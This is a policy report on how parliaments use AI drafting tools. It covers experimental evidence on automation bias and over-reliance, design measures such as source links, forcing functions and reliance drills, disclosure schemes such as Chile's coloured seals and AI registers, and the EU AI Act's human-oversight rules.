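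Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but people using the AI reached only 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, an experienced legislative attorney is well suited to review an AI draft. A member who knows little about fisheries may make an AI's sound estimate of fish stocks worse by correcting it, although she still has to decide how to share out the catch.

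When people chose between fixed options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text, combinations did slightly better, but the gain could be due to chance. The gain also offers legislatures only limited reassurance, because in an experiment that scores only the text, a well-drafted amendment would count as a success even if the member could not explain it.

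*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that adds new studies automatically, estimates an average loss of 0.35 standard deviations. The margins of error of the two estimates overlap, so the higher figure does not show that people have become worse at working with AI.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, although a reviewer who sees the machine's reasons should be able to spot the bad ones. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think this is because checking an explanation often takes as much effort as doing the task.

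In one study, 340 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the exit it suggested. The others also saw its route highlighted, so a wrong answer appeared as a line running through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in large ones it led people to accept fewer wrong answers. In further experiments, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. It also fell when participants earned more for being right.

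Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Suppose one in twenty references in an office's AI drafts is wrong, and each wrong one takes an hour to fix after the member has tabled the amendment. Checking a reference saves 60 ÷ 20 = 3 minutes on average. An aide has good reason to check it if that takes thirty seconds, but good reason to skip it if that takes ten minutes. An explanation therefore helps when it lets people find an error with less effort than redoing the task would take.

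*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only as far as they let people verify the answer, and that this is difficult in most tasks. A maze is an exception, because anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. But if a model explains that it left out clause 14 because the clause is minor, the assistant can't verify that without knowing about the dispute.

Explanations from language models can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions and answers from an invented model. When the model gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, participants agreed with it 78% of the time. Adding an explanation raised this to 83%, while adding links to sources instead lowered it to 68%. With both, agreement was 77%, so the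 explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the links.

The explanations also raised agreement with correct answers, from 67% to 78%, so they made Theta more convincing whether it was right or wrong. Explanations that contradicted themselves did make people more wary, but better models will probably contradict themselves less often. A drafting tool for a legislature should therefore show the source first and the model's argument for its draft second, if at all.

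### Links to the official text

Following a linked citation to an official legal text is the clearest example of a quick check. The "Tenancy Appeals Act" in the housing amendment would have had no text to link to, so the assistant could have found the mistake in seconds.

Citations of real laws that don't support the claim are a bigger problem than citations of invented laws. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations by 15 models. Only 1.6% referred to a law that did not exist, but 45.2% referred to the wrong law. The best model was right 90.3% of the time and the worst 23.1%. A link to the front page of a long Act would hide most of these errors, because the Act is real and the link works. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links to relevant pages can create false trust. The tool should open the exact passage beside the sentence that relies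 on it.

It should also do so without requiring a click. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Careful people may click more, which could explain some of this difference. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of several commercial chatbots rarely checked references either. Rates of hovering and clicking were below 25% on every system, yet users remained satisfied with the answers.

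A second model can do part of the checking. In a test on legal citations, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that accepting an answer only if another model agreed halved the number of wrong citations and kept nearly all the correct ones. But *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models checking citations accept those that give the right case but the wrong page. A parliament could use a second model to decide which references an attorney reads first, but the attorney would still have to read them all.

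Links cannot show the assistant that the summary omits clause 14. A list of skipped clauses would show such omissions, and he could scan it in a minute, though he would still need to know why payment records matter.

### Showing doubt

A tool can also show how confident it is in an answer, so that people know which answers to check more carefully. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and of those marked as low confidence at 3.62. This effect was small, and there was no sign that it differed between right and wrong answers, so a misplaced label misled people about as much as a correct one helped them.

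The eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed also differed on what a chatbot's confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that was right. One thought that a confident chatbot had already checked the answer for her.

That study measured impressions, while *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured what 400 people did with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose the advice so that half was good and half was bad. Participants answered each question alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. One group got ordinary advice, and a second got the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third got advice with highlighting on the words where the model was uncertain, and a fourth got an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table shows how often participants switched to advice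 that differed from their first answer, on logic questions from an American law school entrance test.

| Form of advice | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 66% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| With the answer only implied | 37% | 58% |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced over-reliance. They may also have made people less likely to follow good advice, though those decreases could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. In a second task, estimating quantities, no measure significantly improved that balance.

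The reminder's success is some evidence against the drafting-tool specification's preference for marking particular passages over giving a general warning. However, each participant saw the reminder only a few times, and the researchers expect people to learn to ignore it. The highlights also showed the model's confidence in each word, which is a poor guide to whether a legal claim is true.

Staff may find information about the data more useful than a confidence score, because they can act on the information. For example, if a summary carries a note that it uses the bill as introduced and that the committee has since amended it, staff know to open the amended bill. A warning that a database search had failed might also have helped Allegheny County's screeners, whose faulty risk scores were calculated with zeros in place of real values. This is a guess, since the experiments on confidence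 did not test such notes.

### Judging first and forced pauses

People who see advice first may never form a view of their own. Designers can prevent this with a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the user think. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to reduce uncritical acceptance of AI advice in a study of 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

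When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64% of answers if the advice appeared immediately, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. Forcing raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. But people working without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing made up for less than half of the harm from the bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing did not make people more accurate.

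Participants also tended to rate the designs that protected them best lower. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from forcing than others did, which could be a problem if an office gives the checking to the person least interested in it. Forcing is promising, but a parliament can't count on it to work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists it among the measures with positive effects, but *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias among 373 participants.

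Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not fully protect people either. Everyone in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* answered first, yet those who got ordinary advice still followed more than half of the wrong advice that contradicted them. Experts may resist wrong advice better. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then repeat the task with AI two weeks later. Wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, which is a concern for anyone who reviews amendments under deadline.

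The housing committee member can't judge clause 14 before she knows it exists, but before she opens the summary she can spend two minutes writing down what she needs to find out, such as who objects to the bill and what landlords would gain. If the summary doesn't answer these questions, she has a reason to call someone. Her assistant could note two ways of protecting tenants before he asks the model for an amendment. Writing down questions is safer than writing down conclusions, because a member who has committed herself to a position may accept only the advice that supports it.

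Pauses need more care when people are drafting text than when they are answering a quiz. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most remedies for over-reliance target decisions with correct and incorrect choices, whereas people who write with AI want to work without interruption. A single pause before a member files an amendment is therefore easier to justify than a pause at every paragraph.

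Such a pause may be worthwhile even if it prevents few errors, because a member who pauses over clause 14 and then accepts the draft unchanged has at least made the decision herself. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that the moral problem with deferring to machines is that it interferes with people's agency and their duty to exercise judgement. They therefore recommend building deliberate friction into decision support systems.

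### Training and planted errors

Warning people that an AI system can make mistakes can lead them to check its output more thoroughly. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to select job applicants with an AI dashboard. The experiment had 93 participants, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Those who learned that the system could make errors checked its assessments more thoroughly than those who got only general information. Participants who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this was a correlation, and conscientious people may simply do both.

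A parliament could also show staff real errors from its own tool. Half an hour would be enough to cover an invented Act, a repealed section and a summary with a missing clause. The missing clause is the most important example, because staff who have seen only invented laws may think that checking the references is enough. The main drawbacks are the time required, the need to repeat sessions for new staff, and the risk that people reject good drafts after seeing only bad ones.

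The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. The closest thing to a test in a public institution is Kahn and colleagues' study of West Point cadets, who followed less wrong advice than the public did. The cadets were not randomly assigned to training, however, so training may not explain the difference. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which forcing functions improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias did. Training therefore seems more useful alongside changes to the tool than in place of them.

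Planting errors in practice drafts would test whether these measures work. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose exercises that check whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice, but they do not report a trial. Drills might also keep staff alert, because people who know that a draft may contain a deliberate error have a reason to read it.

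One office would learn little from a single drill. If its staff caught eight of ten planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. If staff across the parliament caught 80 of 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. The secretariat would therefore need to pool results. It would also need to keep each office's score private so that opponents could not use it in a campaign. Even then, staff may read a practice draft more carefully than a real one.

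### Giving reasons for yes as well as no

In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who read that they were responsible for the decision did not check more, although people who expect to justify a decision should have more reason to check it. A legislature that only adds "members remain responsible for all content" to its AI policy is therefore unlikely to increase checking much.

A conversation might work better than a reminder. Before the member tables a disputed amendment, a colleague could question her about it, as in the trial proposed for the drafting tool. An office would have time to do this only for its most important texts. They should talk face to face, because a model can write the member's reasons as easily as it wrote the amendment.

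Uncritical acceptance also depends on which decisions people have to justify. The Home Office tool asks officials for reasons only when they reject a recommendation, which makes accepting it easier. Requiring more effort to accept advice instead can discourage people from using good advice as well as bad. In the estimation task in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, some participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves to find out what the model advised. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, they followed bad advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, and good advice 67% of the time instead of 91%.

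Asking staff for a one-sentence reason whether they accept or reject a draft would remove the bias in favour of either choice, but they could still write "looks fine" without checking. A parliament could test whether this improves checking by randomly assigning some offices to give reasons only for rejections and others to give them for both decisions, then comparing how many planted errors each group accepts and how many good passages it rejects. Its research service would be a sensible place to start, because analysts there handle many bills and already have standards for a good summary.

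## What must be visible for voters to hold decision-makers to account?

Staff who have to write down why they accepted an AI draft may catch more of its mistakes, but voters can use those reasons only if they can see them. Voters don't need a full log of an office's work with a chatbot, which could run to hundreds of pages a month and which almost nobody outside the office would read.

Bovens's account of accountability helps in deciding what to publish because it breaks accountability into four steps: information, questioning, judgement and consequences. In the housing example, voters find out that the member let clause 14 through, a journalist asks her why, voters judge her answer, and they may vote her out at the next election. Each step depends on the ones before it. If nobody outside her office knows that a language model wrote her summary, the journalist will probably ask which landlords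 lobbied her rather than what the summary left out.

Bovens also separates accountability from transparency, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum examines it. A parliament could put all its prompts online without anyone asking about them. Most voters leave the questioning to journalists, opposing parties and groups such as tenants' associations, so a disclosure rule is useful only if they can use the information it makes public.

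### The system, its use and the member's reasons

People who call for transparency about AI may want information about the system, about its use in a particular document, or about the decision-maker's reasons. Information about the system includes its code, data, supplier and test results, and helps outsiders ask whether the parliament should have bought it. Information about use might show that a model drafted the section on tenants' right of appeal and that an attorney checked the references, so a journalist would know what to ask and whom to ask.

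Voters need to know a member's reasons to judge her, because she could use an excellent tool in the approved way and still make a decision they reject. Lazar's argument that those in power owe explanations to the whole political community applies most directly to these reasons. Information alone does not create consequences. Voters and party leaders impose those on the member, and whoever has the power to withdraw the tool decides whether it stays in use.

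Official guidance tends to concentrate on the AI system. The IPU's *Ethical principles* divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication, and defines accountability as the ability to identify who is responsible for each phase of the system's life. A parliament could meet both standards without any member explaining a vote. The IPU does separately advise parliaments to set rules for disclosing AI use in legislative processes.

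For the questioning step, the officials who met in Rome in May 2026 found it helpful to name five functions (user, decision maker, coordinator, product owner and enabler) and make sure that somebody holds each one, without creating new job titles. A journalist who knows who holds each function can ask the product owner why the model's output cites statutes that don't exist, and the decision maker why the amendment favours tenants. If she doesn't know, each may refer her to the other.

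### What registers show

The UK government has a standard format for describing its algorithmic tools, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record begins with a short plain-language description, then gives details such as the tool's owner and supplier, its data, its risks and its part in the decision. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, but departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), counted only 33 published records in January 2025.

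The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems to the Netherlands Court of Audit for its report *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), but only about 5% of those systems were in the register. Part of this gap may be harmless, since the government wanted the riskiest and most influential systems registered first, and some of the others were experiments. The register has grown since then. Still, a citizen who searches a register and finds nothing cannot tell whether the agency has no such system or has failed to list it.

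Chile's Transparency Council, which oversees access to public information, issued recommendations on automated decisions in August 2024. They cover any computer system, however simple, that supports or replaces an official's decision, according to *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno* (Guerra, 2026), a report for Chile's Library of Congress. The Council wants public bodies to publish details of a system without waiting for a request if it affects fundamental rights, for example by allocating subsidies or school places or by helping to impose penalties. It allows secrecy where publication would do certain kinds of harm.

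These schemes were designed for the executive and other public administration, so a legislature that wants a register of its own tools will usually have to set one up. The IPU's collection of use cases is a starting point. *Regulatory impact assistant* (2024), an entry written by Chile's Chamber of Deputies, describes a tool that helps deputies and officials improve or amend a bill so that it is legally correct and feasible. The tool is part of the CAMINAR platform and draws on the Chamber's legal repository and databases. An outsider can learn from such an entry that the tool exists, what it is for and who uses it. They would also want test results and the name of someone responsible for the tool in order to question the Chamber about it.

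Even a perfect register of AI models would not show voters how carefully a member had considered a decision. If a model drafted a housing amendment, its entry in the register would be the same whether or not the member had read the text closely.

### Canada's impact assessments

A register usually describes a system that is already running. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to assess a system before using it to make or support administrative decisions about people. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and likely effects, and the department publishes the results. The answers determine the system's impact level, from I (brief and easily reversible effects) to IV (irreversible effects). At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

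Publication matters because the scoring affects whether a person must make the final decision. A risk score above 50% of the maximum puts a system in level III, where the directive requires a person to do so. Officials also earn points for measures that reduce the risk, and if they earn at least 80% of the available points, the questionnaire takes 15% off the risk score. A system that scores 55% then falls to about 47%, which is level II, where the requirement doesn't apply.

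That may be reasonable if the safeguards are good. But the officials who fill in the questionnaire often want to use the system, and a few generous answers can remove the strictest duty when a system is near the threshold. Because the answers are public, a journalist or an opposition member can challenge them, possibly before the system has harmed anyone.

The directive does not apply to Canada's Parliament, and its questions would not suit a legislature well. A tool that drafts amendments would probably get a low score, because it makes no decisions about individual tenants and a legislature can always change a law again. A legislature would do better to ask whether the tool ever chooses between options the parties disagree on, and whether members can see when it has done so.

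### Chile's coloured seals

In August 2026, the heads of the party groups in Chile's Chamber of Deputies approved a protocol that requires deputies and their teams to declare their use of AI in each document with a coloured seal. Wilson (2026), in *Inteligencia Artificial parlamentaria*, lists the colours: green for no AI, yellow for partial use, red for predominant use and blue for a text without human intervention. The Chamber does not accept texts in the blue category as an official source.

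Anyone can understand the seals at a glance, and a journalist could count them and ask why most of one deputy's bills have red seals. The protocol also covers elected members, whom many parliaments leave out of their AI rules.

But the colours measure how much AI contributed, which is a poor guide to how much its contribution matters. Suppose a deputy writes an amendment herself and asks a model only to fill in the deadline for tenants' appeals. It suggests seven days, too short for most tenants to find a lawyer, and she accepts. Her amendment is marked yellow, while a colleague's press release about a school visit, written almost entirely by a model, has to be marked red. The boundary between red and blue is also uncertain, because a deputy's assistant who has skimmed two pages before forwarding them can say that a human intervened.

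El Mostrador's *Los colores de la IA y las razones de la ley* (2026), an opinion column about the seals, proposes adding a rule of "no algorithmic closure", under which no AI output could end a legislative controversy by itself. A committee chair who announced that a model had found no constitutional problem with a bill would still have to answer, with reasons, the colleagues who see one, whatever the colour of the document's seal.

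Guerra discloses his use of AI better than any of the four colours could. He states that he used ChatGPT to structure the research and to find and process information, and that he wrote the report himself and takes responsibility for it. A deputy who reads this knows to ask whether ChatGPT missed a relevant rule. Guerra also describes the ethics code that Chile's Supreme Court approved in October 2025. Under the code, judges who use AI should record what the tool did and how the final decision rests on their own assessment. The code is only guidance, and judges face no disciplinary action for ignoring this part of it, but such a record connects the tool's use with the judge's reasons, which a colour cannot do.

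### Rules for staff and rules for members

Since 2024, the European Parliament has required its staff to label AI-assisted work, but the rule does not cover members, the people voters elect. Kitson (2026) reports in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* that Metsola wants more openness so that citizens can hold their representatives to account.

The administration's new guidelines, still in preparation in November 2026, may not close the gap, because an administration can instruct its employees but has much less power over elected members. According to Stanciuc, the Parliament may have to change its Rules of Procedure to bind members, which would involve its constitutional affairs committee. Members would then vote on a duty that applies to themselves.

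Other European parliaments also find it easier to regulate staff. COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, a survey by the conference of EU affairs committees from the EU's parliaments, describes binding rules for employees that the Chancellery of the Polish Sejm adopted in November 2025, with examples of permitted and forbidden uses. Eighteen replies to the survey reported AI training for staff alone, and only seven reported training for members too. Seven replies, including the European Parliament's, listed the lack of a formal AI policy, or difficulty in adopting one, as a main challenge.

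Rules and proposals that do cover members often leave them a lot of discretion. Il Sole 24 Ore's *In the House of Commons* explains that the Italian guidelines ask deputies to disclose AI use that had a significant impact on material intended for external audiences. The deputy decides what counts as significant. The rule also doesn't cover internal briefings, such as the summary that omitted clause 14.

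The article connects this rule with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required disclosure of some AI-generated text published to inform the public. The Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility. A member who skims an AI-generated article on housing and signs it might claim that exemption.

Draft guidelines from an MEP for Ireland's Fianna Fáil party show how hard it is to restrict AI use by type of document. The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026) reports that the draft restricts AI in parliamentary questions and constituent correspondence, but also allows it to "assist" in drafting both. It is sensible to distinguish asking a model to shorten a question from asking it what to ask, but neither a list of documents nor a general label saying AI was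 used can show which happened.

In November 2026 the European Parliament also called for a new right to "algorithmic transparency" in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Brussels Times describes this as a right to clearer information about how automated systems make or influence decisions. The resolution does not create the right, and member states would have to agree to change the Charter. The Parliament could require disclosure from its own members much sooner.

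### One amendment from prompt to vote

A useful record for an AI-assisted amendment would show who made the contested choices and why, in a form short enough to read before a vote. The table gives an invented record for the tenants' right of appeal, this time with an attorney involved.

| Stage | What the record contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The member wanted tenants to be able to appeal against eviction. Her assistant gave this aim to the parliament's approved model on Tuesday evening. | Everyone |
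| Draft | The model's name and version, and the laws it retrieved | Everyone |
| Working papers | The full prompts and the first draft | The office, and an auditor if needed |
| Checks | An attorney opened all six references and removed one to a "Tenancy Appeals Act", which does not exist. | Everyone |
| Choices | Tenants have 21 days to appeal, may stay in the flat meanwhile, and may appeal even if they owe rent. The member decided all three points. | Everyone |
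| Alternatives | She rejected compulsory mediation, which a tenants' group had proposed, because she thought it too slow. | Everyone |
| Reasons | "Most arrears in my district come from late benefit payments, and nobody should lose a home over those." | Everyone |
| Vote | Later changes to the text, who asked for them, and how she voted | Everyone, after the vote |

Voters don't need to understand language models to see that the member deliberately included tenants in arrears. A landlord can vote against her for that choice, and someone who lost a home after a late benefit payment may support her for it.

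A journalist could check whether benefit payments cause most of the arrears in the district. She could also compare records from different offices. If thirty offices used the same model and considered the same two alternatives, she would have evidence that the model was narrowing the debate, which she could not get from a single record.

An opponent on the committee could ask how long a landlord must go without rent while an appeal is pending, and the member's published choice commits her to an answer. It would be easier for the opponent to call the amendment machine-made, but the record of choices gives the member a good reply.

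A member could still let a language model write the choices and reasons in her record, but other people could question her about them. If she has never thought about tenants in arrears, she will find it hard to defend her policy on them for long. The parliament's tool could record dates, model versions and sources automatically, and an independent auditor could compare a random sample of records with the working papers. The IPU's advice that the entire system must be auditable would cover these checks. A false entry could then carry the same penalty as any other false declaration by a member.

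The record would not have revealed the problem with clause 14, which came from the summary rather than the amendment. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The interview*, on the Italian guidelines, mentions a similar danger, that a member overlooks a recent law because the AI's overview was incomplete. For disputed bills, the record would therefore need another line naming any AI summary the office relied on and the clauses that summary skipped. The journalist could then see that the summary had skipped clause 14 and ask whether the member had read the clause elsewhere.

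The total workload looks manageable. At ten minutes each, records for the roughly 21,500 amendments that the US House's Office of Legislative Counsel prepared in the 118th Congress would take about 3,600 hours over two years, or roughly one full-time employee's work. But an assistant would have to find those ten minutes in the last hour before a deadline, so a parliament could let members table the text first and complete the record before the vote.

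### Do explanations and labels earn trust?

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested two kinds of transparency in survey experiments. Participants read about a rejected visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud, each involving an algorithm. The experiments varied whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the decision came with an explanation. Explanations had a clearer effect on trust than access did, and some of the effect extended to the official who made the decision. But the results were not consistent across the two cases.

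This supports giving ordinary citizens the reasons for a decision before the code behind it. But trust is an awkward measure of success, because an agency can gain it by explaining a bad decision persuasively. Similarly, explanations made wrong answers more convincing in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. A more useful test for accountability would show citizens good and bad decisions, with and without explanations, and measure whether the explanations help them tell good decisions from bad ones.

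Disclosing AI use seems to lower trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments about people such as professors, analysts and managers, and found that participants had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. The effect was the same whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

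A member who thinks only about her reputation may therefore decide to keep quiet. Suppose she loses 10 points of trust if she discloses and 20 if she is found out. She then loses less on average by concealing, as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. For a well-edited paragraph, the chance is probably far lower. Members also have reason to expect a reaction. In Colombia, a proposition that members of Congress drafted with ChatGPT set off a debate about ethics and transparency, according to Pulzo's *Congresistas de Colombia usan inteligencia artificial para redactar proposición legislativa* (2026).

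Random audits would make undisclosed AI use more likely to be discovered, at least for approved tools that keep logs. A parliament could also try to reduce the distrust that disclosure can cause. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, found that the label made readers in the United States and Britain rate headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Readers assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines with no human supervision. A more exact statement, such as "A model drafted this clause; an attorney checked it and the member chose its terms", might avoid some of that distrust. The experiments did not involve legislators, and distrust may also fade as more people use AI in their own work, so a parliament should test its wording on its own citizens.

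A parliament should not treat every loss of trust as a failure. If a disclosure reveals that a member forwarded a model's text without reading it, her voters ought to trust her less.

### Seeing without understanding

In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) dispute the idea that people can govern a system by looking inside it. They list ten limits of transparency. For example, people may see a system's parts without understanding how it behaves, or understand it but have no power to change anything. An institution can hide what matters by publishing too much, and a system can change after people have inspected it.

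A serious objection to publishing code and leaving the public to examine it is that a language model consists of billions of numbers, which mean nothing to a tenant and little to an expert who reads them one by one. Register entries are also limited, because they describe a system at one point in time. An entry for Allegheny County's risk tool would probably not have mentioned that some database queries were returning zeros.

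Information about the system is still useful if someone has the skill and authority to examine it, as researchers did in Allegheny and state auditors did in Poland. Voters could use the conclusions of both analyses without repeating them. A parliament can therefore give auditors and researchers deep access and give the public a short account of what they find.

The point about power is harder to answer. If a journalist discovers that a member did not understand her own amendment, and the member declines to comment, the disclosure achieves little before the next election. A parliament could strengthen the questioning step by letting any committee member demand an answer about a published record before the vote. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and institutions in a system as well as its technology. The amendment record does a little of this, since it shows how the text passed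 from the assistant to the model, the attorney and the member.

### Private drafts and yellow labels

Members and their staff need some privacy to think. A staff member may ask a model for the best arguments against his own party's policy, or try out a compromise that the party has not approved. If a disclosure rule made every prompt public, he would ask more cautious questions or use AI on his own phone, and the rule would increase shadow AI. Opponents could also read an office's strategy before the debate.

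For these reasons, the amendment record keeps working papers private but publishes the member's choices and reasons. An experiment that predates chatbots offers some support for this. De Fine Licht and colleagues (2014), in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, tested how people responded to decisions in schools. Decision-makers who met behind closed doors could gain acceptance by carefully justifying the result afterwards. Open meetings gained more acceptance only when the discussion came close to an ideal of reasoned debate. But people can accept a dishonest justification, so an auditor should be able to open the working papers when there is evidence that a record is false.

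Labels can also become so common that people stop noticing them. AI already helps with search, translation and spelling, so within a few years nearly every document in Chile's Chamber could be labelled yellow. Readers would learn almost nothing from the colour, and staff might apply it without thinking. Deputies could also mark everything yellow to be safe, which would hide the documents where AI made a political choice.

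A parliament can delay this by exempting routine help, such as correcting a comma, from labelling. For everything else, it could replace the colour label with a sentence saying what the model did and who checked it. Staff could copy and paste that sentence too, but an auditor can check it against the logs. If the sentence names the attorney who opened the references, anyone who doubts it can also ask the attorney.

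## Can human oversight do what the law expects of it?

An attorney who checks an amendment can answer for it only if she had a real chance to reject it. European and British laws on automated decisions rely heavily on reviewers like her. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, mentions automation bias.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps to decide who gets state benefits. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider, usually the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The amount of oversight must match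 the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Providers can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both.

The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
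- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

The fifth paragraph applies only to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The AI Act's duty on automation bias only requires awareness, which is a weak safeguard because people can know about a bias and still have it. In the mayor's budget experiment, for example, participants who recognised their chatbot's slant showed no sign of resisting it better. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether the Act should regulate the risk itself. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes in the workplace. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but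 it cannot give a Polish job centre clerk more time or a more forgiving supervisor. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it does not say how long a review should take.

The Act also sets no pass mark for "effective" oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that defining one and developing tests for it will be hard. Without a pass mark, it is unclear whether the official who corrected 60% of the wrong recommendations on rent support, for example, exercised effective oversight.

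Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed it (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, policing and courts.

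### A judge's draft and a member's draft

Even then, Article 14 will not cover most of the tools that legislatures use for their political work. Annex III has a heading for "democratic processes", but the only democratic uses listed under it are influencing an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The same heading also covers tools that help judicial authorities research the law and apply it to particular facts. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives no example of a tool for drafting or analysing legislation. It mentions software that monitors the amendments elected officials submit, but classes it as not high-risk because its purpose is to inform people.

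Oddly, a program that drafts a judgment is high-risk but one that drafts a statute is not, although a bad statute can affect every tenant in the country. Similarly, a program that picks out the key arguments from a court transcript may be high-risk, but one that picks out the main points of a bill is not. If the housing committee member put a chatbot on her website to persuade voters to support the bill, it would probably be high-risk, while the model that summarised the bill for her and left out clause 14 would not be.

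The Commission's examples could still change. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy expected final guidelines by the end of 2026. But guidelines can only interpret the list in Annex III, so adding a category for legislation would require a change to the law. A parliament's AI tools can also be high-risk for other reasons, for instance if its personnel office uses them to rank job applicants.

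Gangi Chiodo was right to call the omission a significant gap. There is a case for the omission, since a benefits decision may take effect the same day, whereas a bill goes through committees, debates and votes before it affects anybody. But those stages protect tenants only if somebody involved in them reads the bill.

### When is a decision automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

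The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a large gap. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends which students to admit. The system falls outside Article 22 if an employee makes the final decision, but that employee might approve every recommendation. European data protection authorities have therefore advised that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture".

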